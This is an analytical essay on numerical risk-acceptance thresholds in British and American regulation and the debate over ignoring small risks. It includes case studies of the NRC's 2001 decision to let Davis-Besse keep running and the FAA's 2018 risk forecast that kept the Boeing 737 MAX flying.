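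British regulators built a more complete system around the same number. After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published guidance in 1988 on how much nuclear risk people should have to tolerate. It revised the guidance in 1992 and extended the approach to other industries in 2001.

The framework sets two thresholds for the annual risk of death. Above the upper one, which HSE put at 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. Below the lower one, 1 in a million for either group, the risk is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

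ALARP requires precautions at lower probabilities than the break-even rule does. Under a 1949 court ruling, an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If that means more than ten times the expected loss prevented, the employer must act when the probability exceeds C/(10eL), a tenth of the ordinary break-even probability. For a £1 million safety system that would entirely prevent a £1 billion accident, the ordinary rule requires the system when the accident's probability exceeds 0.1%, and this version of ALARP requires it above 0.01%.

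Koessler and colleagues give the British nuclear limits for the public as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant-year. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's principles define them slightly differently, as the yearly risk of death to a person off the site from accidents anywhere on the site. The limits therefore apply to all the reactors on a site combined, so adding a reactor does not raise them. According to the principles, inspectors will not normally press for more improvements once an operator reaches the lower limit, but the law still requires any that are reasonably practicable.

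A limit on individual risk does not reflect how many people an accident could kill at once. In 2001, HSE therefore added a guideline for large accidents. HSE considers the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

### The American nuclear safety goals

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead defined its safety goals as a proportion of existing risks. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

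About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the first goal is about 5 in 10 million per year. About 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the second is about 2 in a million per year. Both are close to the lower British line, but they are goals for the regulatory system as a whole, and a plant does not have to shut down for exceeding them. Koessler and colleagues describe the American regulators as unusual in using risk thresholds mainly to decide which safety measures to require. The commission has also limited how much a change to a plant may increase the frequency of core damage.

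The British and American numbers look more alike than they are, because some are risks per year and others are risks over a lifetime. The figures in the last column of this table are based on constant exposure for 70 years, or 45 years for workers.

| Number | Risk as stated | Risk over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| FDA limit for animal drugs | 1 in 1 million per lifetime (cancer in test animals) | 1 in 1 million |
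| EPA range for waste sites | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 per lifetime (cancer) | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 |
| British lower line | 1 in 1 million per year (death) | about 1 in 14,000 |
| British upper line, public | 1 in 10,000 per year (death) | about 1 in 140 |
| British upper line, workers | 1 in 1,000 per year (death) | about 1 in 23 |
| US nuclear goal, accidents | about 5 in 10 million per year (prompt death) | about 1 in 29,000 |
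| US nuclear goal, cancer | about 2 in 1 million per year (fatal cancer) | about 1 in 7,000 |

Britain's limit for a "broadly acceptable" risk is one in a million per year, while the FDA's limit is one in a million over a lifetime, so the British limit is about 70 times higher.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its regulations within 18 months. He told it to reconsider the linear model of radiation risk and the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP. The order did not change the 0.1% goals, but dropping the linear model could make the cancer goal easier to meet, because a plant's estimated cancer risk would be lower if small doses were assumed to do less harm.

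### What the numbers rest on

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr offered one way to justify a threshold, which was to compare a new risk with risks people already accept. Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"* explains that he separated voluntary risks, such as rock climbing, from involuntary ones. He concluded from accident statistics and estimates of benefit that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from equally beneficial involuntary ones.

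For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on a person's annual risk of death, similar to the risks of routine living. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, quote this proposal and a much lower design target, about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. The upper bound matches the limit that HSE later set for the public. Khlaaf and West also stress that Starr wanted technical experts to measure risks and democratic institutions to decide which to accept.

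The weakness of Starr's method is that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or cannot avoid it. A limit set by comparison with other risks also changes when those risks change. The first nuclear safety goal compares the risk from a reactor with the risk from other accidents, which include accidental drug overdoses. American deaths from these overdoses have risen sharply since 1986, so the goal, read literally, now permits a more dangerous reactor than it did then.

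Balancing costs and benefits avoids this problem and is the reasoning behind both the break-even formula and ALARP. But it can leave a few people facing a high risk. *Finkel Johnson and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes* (2024) quotes an example from the researchers Finkel and Johnson, in which a policy would remove a 1 in 100 risk from 1,000 people at a cost of $1 to each of 100 million others. If the risk is of death, the policy saves about ten lives for $100 million, or $10 million each. It therefore fails the test at the $6.5 million per life that Stern and Wiener used for terrorism, even though nobody would pay more than $1. An upper limit like the British one protects the people at high risk whatever the cost. Finkel and Johnson asked members of the public what risks they considered negligible or intolerable. Using their answers to set limits would at least be more democratic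 than using Mantel's arbitrary number.

The remaining justification is de minimis, named after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The British lower line and the FDA's one in a million both depend on something like it, although the FDA insisted in 1987 that it was only defining "no residue" and not applying the legal doctrine.

### The argument against ignoring small risks

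In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, the philosophers Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that no probability is low enough to ignore in principle. Whether a risk is trivial depends partly on how many people face it. A one-in-a-million risk of death to each person will probably kill nobody in a town of 1,000, but it can be expected to kill about 300 people in a country of 300 million. If each town considers the risk separately and ignores it, the country has ignored about 300 expected deaths.

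Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that the obvious answer, assessing the whole population at once, makes the principle unusable. A regulator considering a new chemical would have to estimate its effects on everyone, including people in the future, and the effects of other chemicals that companies might introduce later. This would take more work than an ordinary assessment, when the main attraction of ignoring small risks is that it saves work.

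A risk can also be split into parts that each fall below the threshold. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, recount an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. Suppose that officials ignore risks below 1 in 15,000, and that a house has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing one type of asbestos and the same chance of containing another. Each risk is below the threshold, but if the house cannot contain both types, the chance that it contains asbestos is 1 in 10,000, which is above it. Whether officials ignore the asbestos therefore depends on whether they assess the two types separately or together.

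Any permission limit that applies to each case separately can allow a combined risk above the limit. If a regulator with a 1% limit approves ten independent plants, each with a 0.5% chance of a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5%. The FDA's rule has the same problem because it applies to each drug separately. If people consumed residues of 100 drugs, each exactly at the one-in-a-million limit, the combined risk could be about one in 10,000.

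To avoid this problem, Smith proposes in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, meaning that they would need a special explanation, instead of those that are sufficiently improbable. Abnormality does not add up as probability does, so asbestos of either type is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, and splitting the risk makes no difference. Lundgren and Stefánsson object that abnormal outcomes can be common or especially severe. An extreme concentration of radon, a natural radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, is more abnormal than a moderate one and also more dangerous.

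Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) report in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* that the risk researchers Aven and Seif defend the principle as useful in practice. This defence has some merit, because agencies cannot investigate every conceivable hazard, and a rough cut-off may direct their attention better than no rule. It works best if the agency applies it to the total risk from a source, as the British nuclear regulator does with a site, and also checks the number of expected deaths. An operator then cannot pass simply by dividing one source into smaller parts, although the cut-off can still miss the combined effect of many sources.

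Another of Lundgren and Stefánsson's arguments applies only to rules under which officials ignore small risks completely. Two playground paints might be identical except that one has a tiny chance of causing cancer in children with a rare condition. If officials ignore that chance, they have no reason to prefer the safer paint, even when it costs nothing extra. The British nuclear rules avoid this mistake because operators must still make reasonably practicable improvements when a risk is below the lower line, including any that are free.

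## The Davis-Besse reactor shutdown that was postponed on a risk estimate

In November 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide whether to shut down Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio, for an urgent inspection. Its staff worked out how much a delay would add to the plant's core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per year that overheat and damage a reactor's fuel. The NRC accepted the risk, and the plant ran for about seven more weeks. Workers then inspected the plant and found that acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

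### Cracked nozzles and a compromise date

The lid, or vessel head, was a six-inch-thick cap of carbon steel. Sixty-nine metal tubes called nozzles passed through it and held the equipment that moves the control rods. In the spring of 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. A nozzle with such a crack could snap. The pressure inside the vessel would then shoot it out, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

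In August the NRC asked the plants most like Oconee either to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, which meant shutting down, or to justify waiting. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the owners of all but two of the most susceptible reactors agreed to the date. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the plant at the end of March 2002. The NRC's staff drafted a shutdown order and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November.

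A week later, FirstEnergy presented a revised risk assessment at a public meeting and committed to shutting the reactor down on 16 February 2002 (NRC, *Status of the Staff's Review*). It also offered to run the reactor slightly cooler, which one NRC official dismissed as "window dressing", and to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. The staff thought the operator would reduce the risk significantly, but learned after approving the delay that the operator would have other duties. NIRS (2002), a group that campaigns against nuclear power, also lists a promise to postpone maintenance on the emergency cooling pumps. The NRC accepted the offer and never issued the order.

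After the shutdown, workers cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head and found three cracked nozzles, much as the staff had predicted. They also found a cavity in the head, which the staff had not predicted. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the cracks and corroded the steel down to the vessel's stainless steel lining, which was about a fifth of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold back the pressure, and it had bulged slightly and begun to crack. If it had burst and the back-up cooling had also failed, the core would probably have melted. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

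### How the staff reached five in a million

The staff needed two numbers. For the frequency with which a nozzle would break off and let the coolant escape, they used 2×10⁻² per year, or one in 50. For the probability that such a leak would go on to damage the core, they used FirstEnergy's estimate of 2.7×10⁻³, or about one in 370. Multiplying the two gives the increase in core damage frequency:

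(2 × 10⁻²) × (2.7 × 10⁻³) = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year

That is 54 in a million per year. Seven weeks is about 0.13 of a year, so the delay added about 7 in a million to the probability of core damage. The staff used 5 in a million instead. NRC officials later explained that they had counted seven weeks as a tenth of a year, which gives 5.4 in a million, and had then lowered the result to 5 to account for uncertainties, although an allowance for uncertainty would normally raise a risk estimate.

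Three nuclear engineers reconstructed for GAO how the figure of one in 50 was derived. FirstEnergy started from 16 leaking nozzles at five similar reactors over about 15 reactor-years, or 1.1 leaks per reactor-year. It then estimated how often inspectors would miss a leak and how often the crack would grow until the nozzle broke, and arrived at 2.58 nozzle failures per 1,000 years. It left out the four nozzles at the centre of the head, which it considered safe from dangerous cracking, but three of them turned out to have cracked right through.

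The NRC's staff gave FirstEnergy much less credit for its past inspections, partly because its inspection records were poor. This raised the estimated frequency to 34 per 1,000 years. An official then cut it to 20 per 1,000 years, or one in 50 years, to reflect a best estimate instead of a more cautious one. In February 2004 the NRC could not explain the cut any further.

### The dispute over the exposure period

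The NRC had no specific guidance for this kind of shutdown decision, and its national safety goals apply to regulation as a whole. The staff therefore used Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the agency had written for owners who wanted to change their licences. The guide sorts changes by how much they add to a plant's core damage frequency. The NRC generally refuses a change that adds 10 in a million (10⁻⁵) or more per year. It considers a change that adds between 1 and 10 in a million but requires more analysis, and it generally considers a change that adds less than 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) without the extra analysis.

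GAO put Davis-Besse's increase in core damage frequency at 54 in a million per year, more than five times the level at which the NRC would normally refuse. That increase would have roughly doubled the plant's existing frequency.

The NRC (2004) replied that 54 in a million was an intermediate step in the calculation. It was the increase from running the plant for a whole year without an inspection, which nobody was considering. Since the plant was going to run for only seven weeks, the staff multiplied by that fraction of the year and got an annual average of about 5 in a million, which falls in the middle band. The NRC pointed out that without this step, a seven-week delay would appear as risky as a one-year delay.

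This argument is strong because, under the break-even rule, the benefit of stopping seven weeks earlier is the harm prevented in those weeks, so the plant's risk over a hypothetical full year is irrelevant.

GAO's consultants objected that averaging can make any brief danger look acceptable. They compared it to a driver who goes 100 miles per hour for a tenth of the time, leaves the car in the garage for the rest, and claims an average speed of 10 miles per hour. Averaged over ten years, the risk from the same seven weeks would look negligible. Their objection makes sense if the guide's bands limit how dangerous an activity is while it is going on, as a speed limit does, but the NRC treated them as a limit on the total danger in a year.

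GAO found no basis for the averaging in any NRC guidance, and no evidence that the staff had used it before February 2004, by which time the consultants had challenged the higher figure. NIRS quotes a staff report of 30 November 2001, which acknowledged that the delay could produce values "above the normally accepted guidelines" without posing an undue risk to the public. Some officials therefore seem to have thought at the time that they might be exceeding the guideline and that this was acceptable.

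Whether Davis-Besse passed also depended on the nozzle-failure frequency. This table applies both methods to the three frequencies, counting seven weeks as 0.13 of a year.

| Nozzle failures per 1,000 years | Increase in core damage frequency while running, per million per year | Increase averaged over the year, per million per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (FirstEnergy) | 7 (more analysis) | 0.9 (generally considered) |
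| 34 (NRC staff, before the cut) | 92 (generally refused) | 12 (generally refused) |
| 20 (NRC staff, after the cut) | 54 (generally refused) | 7 (more analysis) |

If the official had not lowered the estimated nozzle-failure frequency, the plant would have failed the test by either method. It would have passed on the average only if the staff had also rounded seven weeks down to a tenth of a year, which gives 9 in a million.

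Whether the delay met the limit also depended on its length. At 54 in a million per year, the reactor could run for just under ten weeks past the deadline before the annual average reached the limit of 10 in a million. FirstEnergy's original plan to run until the end of March, about 13 weeks past the deadline, would have averaged 13 in a million and exceeded the limit.

The estimate of added risk also depended on the starting date. The NRC's inspector general, who investigated the decision in 2002, found that the 31 December deadline had no scientific basis and simply gave owners about five months to arrange an inspection. If the cracks were equally dangerous throughout, the added risk between the NRC's request in August and 16 February was about 28 in a million. The NRC could fairly answer that by late November it could not change the risk from the earlier months. But an owner could use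 the same reasoning to obtain one short extension after another, unless the regulator added up their risks.

GAO also cited a guideline for temporarily relaxing a plant's operating rules, under which the added probability of core damage should not exceed 0.5 in a million (5×10⁻⁷). The staff's estimate was ten times this limit. The NRC replied that the limit applies only to how long a plant may run with equipment out of service, and is meant to prevent very high risks lasting a few hours. A plant with a core damage frequency of one in 1,000 per year would reach it in about four and a half hours. GAO conceded that the guideline was not directly relevant, but said an NRC official had named it as one the agency used to judge the delay.

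### The corrosion that the model left out

The staff modelled only one way for the head to fail, in which a crack grew around a nozzle until the nozzle broke off. They left out cracks running along a nozzle, which are less likely to break it but still let water out. They also assumed that leaking water would flash into steam and leave harmless dry crystals of boric acid. Some of the water stayed liquid, and as it evaporated, the acid in it became more concentrated and corrosive.

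An industry study had already found in 1987 that concentrated boric acid could eat away up to four inches of steel a year. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, a brochure on the lessons of the incident, recounts that in 1993 the industry and the NRC considered whether leaking nozzles could cause extensive corrosion of a vessel head. They thought it unlikely because they expected someone to detect the leak first.

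People at Davis-Besse saw signs of the damage to the reactor head but did not recognise them. Workers cleaned boric acid out of the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the head in 2000. Unexplained leakage from the cooling system had risen from about 0.06 gallons per minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, but the NRC did not pursue it aggressively because its limit was 1 gallon per minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons per minute. The fixed threshold gave false reassurance, because a leak far below it was enough to destroy the head.

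The NRC argued that any risk assessment assumes the owner's information is complete and accurate. Its staff understood that FirstEnergy had tried to clean the head during earlier shutdowns. At the other reactors of the same make, leaks had left small amounts of dry crystals and caused no corrosion. GAO replied that the model should have covered known hazards whatever an individual owner reported.

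The NRC also said that an inspection on 31 December would have found the same corrosion. This is plausible if the cavity grew slowly, and the agency's inspection team concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. But in 2007 the NRC learned of an analysis that FirstEnergy had commissioned for an insurance arbitration. According to that analysis, the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks, in which case much of the damage might have happened during the delay. FirstEnergy had a financial interest in the arbitration, so this analysis is weaker evidence than an independent one.

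Estimates of how long the lining would have lasted also varied. In May 2004 the NRC's preliminary estimate was another 2 to 13 months. The reactor operated at 2,185 pounds per square inch. A study for FirstEnergy found that the lining could withstand more than 5,000, but in two laboratory tests on a spare vessel head with an artificial cavity, it burst at 2,000 and 2,700.

The staff never calculated the uncertainty in their estimate. The NRC told GAO's consultants that it believed its core damage results were accurate to within a factor of 2 or 3, but gave no basis. Even a factor of 2 around the annual average of 7 in a million gives a range of 3.5 to 14 in a million, so the staff could not have known whether the true figure was above 10 in a million. GAO's preferred figure of 54 in a million would still be above 10 in a million if it were three times too high. The consultants thought the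 real uncertainty was probably so large that the NRC's estimate was of questionable value.

### Proof that only a shutdown could provide

Regulatory Guide 1.174 contains five principles, only one of which concerns the increase in core damage frequency. The others concern compliance with the rules, layers of defence, safety margins and monitoring. In mid-September 2001 NRC staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only the principle on compliance, and by late November they doubted that too. GAO could not determine how the staff then came to accept the delay, because the NRC did not write down its reasons until December 2002. Some officials said they had relied largely on the risk estimate, while one said he had not used it at all.

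The NRC saw this mix of probability and engineering judgment as an advantage. Its metal-fracture specialists had given more weight to the remaining strength of cracked nozzles than to the risk estimate. The agency maintained that its guidance was sufficient for the vast majority of shutdown decisions, and that senior managers should decide the rest after consulting experts.

Davis-Besse's licence also contained a rule that did not depend on probability. It allowed no leakage through the reactor vessel or the other parts that hold the pressurised coolant, and required a shutdown within 36 hours if anyone found such a leak. The six other reactors of the same make all had leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. But NRC officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown under this rule. GAO called this a "Catch-22", because the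 NRC could get that proof only by shutting the reactor down and inspecting it.

The inspector general concluded that the NRC had informally come to require "absolute proof" of a safety problem before shutting down a plant. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, rejected this conclusion on behalf of the commission, which he chaired. He explained that the draft order did not rely on a proven leak and so did not require such proof. He had no doubt that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to justify a later date.

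The August request formally put the burden of proof on the owners, as a permission limit does, but some of it shifted to the staff in practice. According to the inspector general, the staff had to explain why 31 December mattered more for safety than, for instance, 1 January. Nobody can justify a particular date that way, just as nobody can show that a risk of 10 in a million is much worse than one of 9.9.

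### The owner's finances

The inspector general found that the NRC allowed the delay mainly to spare FirstEnergy some of the cost of an early shutdown. Meserve called this incorrect. He wrote that the NRC considers costs only once it is satisfied that the public has adequate protection, and that the relevant staff had unanimously agreed there was no significant safety concern. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the claim. Its consultants reported significant financial pressure from the plant to delay, but found no cost-benefit analysis.

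A rough cost-benefit analysis would have favoured FirstEnergy. Replacing the plant's electricity during a routine 42-day refuelling in 2000 cost about $23 million. If a separate inspection shutdown had cost the same, and the added risk was 7 in a million, stopping early would have paid for itself only if core damage would cause a loss of more than about $3.3 trillion. The NRC's limit of 10 in a million is therefore much stricter than a break-even calculation unless the potential loss is enormous. If the risk estimate was roughly right, cost could be a good reason to wait.

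### The estimate made afterwards

In September 2004 the NRC (2004) published a preliminary estimate, based on what investigators had since learned, that the probability of core damage had been about 6 in 1,000. That is 1,200 times the 5 in a million that the staff had used. But the later estimate covers the whole year from February 2001 to February 2002, and it includes two faults that FirstEnergy discovered after the shutdown: debris could have blocked the supply of recirculated cooling water, and it could have damaged the emergency pumps.

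The new figure is about 110 times the staff's estimate of 54 in a million for a full year. The damage to the head contributed more to it than either of the other faults did alone. When the analysts varied their assumptions, their results ranged from a few in 1,000 to a few in 100. The NRC ranked only four events at American reactors since 1979 as more serious, including the Three Mile Island accident.

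If the risk was spread evenly over the year, the chance of core damage during the seven-week delay was about 780 in a million. At that probability, a $23 million shutdown would have been worthwhile if core damage would cost more than about $30 billion. If the cavity was growing, more of the risk would have fallen in the final weeks, which strengthens the case for shutting down.

Meserve had already objected to judging the staff by what they learned later, which he called "Monday-morning quarterbacking". The nozzle cracks were within the range the staff had predicted, and the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* cites this as confirmation that, corrosion aside, the decision was adequate. GAO did not necessarily question the decision either, given what the NRC knew and that no accident occurred, but it criticized the process. The lack of an accident is weak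 evidence, though, because even at a risk of 6 in 1,000 the plant would very probably have gone the year without one.

It is fairer to judge the decision by what a careful analyst could have concluded in November 2001. The analyst could have allowed a 1% chance that some overlooked problem had already made the plant as dangerous as it later proved to be. That would have added 1% of 780 in a million, or about 8 in a million, to the 7 in a million from nozzle cracks. The total of 15 in a million is above the guide's limit of 10, even with the NRC's own method of averaging. A purely financial comparison might still have favoured waiting, but the staff could no longer have placed the delay in the middle band.

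## The Boeing 737 MAX fleet kept flying after a risk estimate

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Five weeks later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the flaw behind the crash would cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while it waited for the fix, as the nuclear regulator had let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

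### Where one in a billion comes from

European certification guidance explains the arithmetic behind the limit of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight-hour for failures that would destroy an airliner. Airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to be no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one serious accident per 10 million hours. Nobody could check that total without analysing every system at once. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the total equally among them:

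10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

According to the guidance, the figure of 100 is arbitrary. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have system-caused accidents at ten times the historical rate.

Nobody can confirm such a low rate by testing, either. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 70 years to fly a billion hours. Manufacturers have to show by analysis that their aircraft meet the limit, so the result depends heavily on which failures they decide to analyse.

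### How the software avoided the strictest analysis

The limit is looser for less serious failures. A "hazardous" failure may occur up to once in 10 million flight-hours, and a "major" one up to once in 100,000.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it handle differently when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the plane at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and a faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly.

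Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, this rating meant that Boeing did not have to use the more rigorous methods required for analyzing hazardous and catastrophic failures. The rating also allowed a probability 10,000 times as high as the limit for a catastrophic failure.

The rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. FAA guidance allowed them four seconds to react. In late 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

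Boeing changed MCAS during flight testing but did not repeat its failure analysis, and its hazard table still listed the software's preliminary limits. Boeing also judged that repeated activations would be no worse than a single one. In December 2018 it described these gaps to the FAA and concluded that none had broken the rules. The FAA agreed early the next year. The one-in-a-billion limit offered no protection because Boeing had not classified the failure as one the limit applied to.

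### The forecast of 15 crashes

For faults in aircraft already in service, the FAA uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review that Congress ordered after the crashes, gives the basic formula:

fleet risk = expected number of occurrences × probability that an occurrence leads to an accident × severity

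A draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* works through an invented example. An electrical part in a passenger entertainment unit has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight-hours. The fleet will fly about 8.5 million more hours, so the analyst expects another 8.8 short circuits. The analyst puts the chance that one burns through the case at 1 in 9, the chance that this starts an uncontrollable fire at 1 in 20, and the chance that the fire causes a crash at 9 in 10. The product of these probabilities is 0.005. On average, such a crash kills 68% of the people on board, so the fleet risk is 8.8 × 0.005 × 0.68, or 0.03.

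The 1 in 9 comes from the nine recorded cases, but the 1 in 20 is a judgment. The handbook's worksheet for the same example lists 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 20, which would make the fleet risk five times as high.

The FAA's assessment of 3 December 2018 estimated the risk from a faulty sensor triggering MCAS on the 737 MAX, assuming that one crew in 100 would fail to cope. It predicted 15.4 fatal crashes and about 2,921 deaths over the life of an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives that life as about 45 years, while the House committee gives 30, so the estimate works out to one crash every two or three years.

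### What the forecast was compared with

The FAA's 2011 handbook contained several numerical guidelines, which the National Academies reproduce. This table sets them beside the figures for the 737 MAX.

| Measure | Guideline | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents over the fleet's remaining life without a fix, weighted by the share of occupants killed | 0.02 | 15.4 |
| Deaths expected while a fix is under way | 3 | apparently 2.01 |
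| One person's risk of death without a fix | 1 in 10 million per flight-hour | about 1 in 28 million |
| One person's risk at which urgent action may be necessary | 1 in 1 million per flight-hour | about 1 in 28 million |
| One person's risk at which the aircraft should not carry passengers | 1 in 100,000 per flight-hour | about 1 in 28 million |

The FAA's worksheet appears to show the figure 2.01 in the hearing record published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). The individual risk is a rough calculation from the forecast, assuming a 30-year fleet life and 3,000 flight-hours per aircraft per year.

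The forecast was 770 times the guideline of 0.02, which made the case for requiring a fix overwhelming. The estimates were below the separate guidelines for whether the aircraft could carry passengers in the meantime. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) records a complaint by Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, that the risk far exceeded one in a billion. He was right, since 1 in 28 million is about 36 times that limit, but the limit applies to designs. For aircraft in service, the FAA's guidelines advise against carrying any passengers only when the risk is more than 10,000 times that limit.

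The estimate was much closer to the guideline of three deaths. If 350 aircraft flew for the seven months until Boeing was due to finish the fix, the forecast implies about 4 deaths assuming a 30-year fleet life and 2.8 assuming a 45-year one. An assumption as minor as the aircraft's retirement age could therefore put the estimate above or below the guideline.

None of these numbers was a trigger for grounding. Only the head of the FAA can ground a type of aircraft. The National Academies found that the agency gave its engineers no threshold for recommending a grounding, and thought that it should not give them one.

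### One assumption about pilots

The forecast rises and falls in direct proportion to the share of crews who fail to cope.

| Crews that fail to cope | Fatal crashes over the fleet's life | Deaths expected before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 20 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 100 |

The assumption that crews would fail 1% of the time barely affected the need for a fix, because the forecast would have dropped below 0.02 only if crews failed less than once in 77,000 activations. But the decision to keep flying depended heavily on it, because a failure rate of 1.5% would have raised the expected deaths before the fix to the guideline of three. Nobody had data good enough to distinguish a rate of 1.5% from 1%.

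Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he had once chosen such a number for a different assessment. He asked several FAA pilots how often a crew would respond wrongly to a particular failure, and their answers varied hugely. He settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable average. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

By December 2018 faulty sensor readings had triggered MCAS on two known flights. The crew recovered on the first, and the second was the Lion Air crash. If only one crew in 100 fails, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts is about 2%. The two flights are only weak evidence against the 1 in 100 assumption, because the FAA made its assessment after a crash had drawn attention to the problem, and pilots had since received new instructions. But together with the simulator test, which Boeing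 had kept to itself, they were a good reason to also estimate the risk with a failure rate of 1 in 10.

### The FAA's defence and the second crash

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if a faulty sensor made the aircraft push its nose down, but it did not mention MCAS. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA's review board considered the directive and Boeing's own guidance sufficient until new software was ready. Boeing said its own risk analysis agreed with the FAA's. According to Aerospace America (2019), Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, told the House committee that "immediate aggressive action was being taken".

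Part of this defence is sound. The estimated 15 crashes were spread over decades, and nobody intended to leave the flaw in place that long. The relevant exposure period was the few months until the fix. The nuclear regulator had made the same argument about its seven-week delay.

But the FAA's forecast of 15 crashes already assumed that the directive was in force, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Exposure to the risk also grew as Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. In late November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish", while the FAA expected it by July 2019. The FAA did not clear the aircraft to fly again until November 2020, after its review had expanded well beyond the original fix.

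The estimate doesn't seem to have reached the people who most needed it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with its details. In February 2019 he and other officials described the Lion Air crash to DeFazio as a "one-off".

A break-even calculation would also have favoured flying on. At the $6.5 million per life that Stern and Wiener used for terrorism, preventing two expected deaths is worth $13 million, or about $37,000 for each of 350 aircraft. Grounding a new airliner for seven months costs far more. If half of all crews failed, the benefit would be nearly $1.9 million per aircraft, much closer to the cost of grounding it. These figures leave out the value of the aircraft and the damage to public trust, but they suggest that the FAA erred more in making the estimate than in acting on it.

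The Ethiopian crash came 14 weeks after the assessment. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of a crash in that time was about 1%. If half of all crews failed, it would have been nearly 40%. The crash was therefore strong evidence that the crew assumption had been too optimistic. The FAA grounded the fleet three days after the crash. It told FlightGlobal that another TARAM assessment, completed the day before the grounding, had supported the decision.

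### The reviews and the revised guidelines

In the House committee's report, its Democratic staff blamed the crashes on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The staff said both organisations had gambled with public safety after the first crash. Because Boeing and the FAA maintained that the aircraft had complied with the rules, the committee concluded that the rules were fundamentally flawed. Dickson had told the hearing that the system was not broken but needed to improve. Sam Graves, the senior Republican, considered the investigation incomplete because the committee had not yet heard from the officials in charge when the FAA certified the aircraft.

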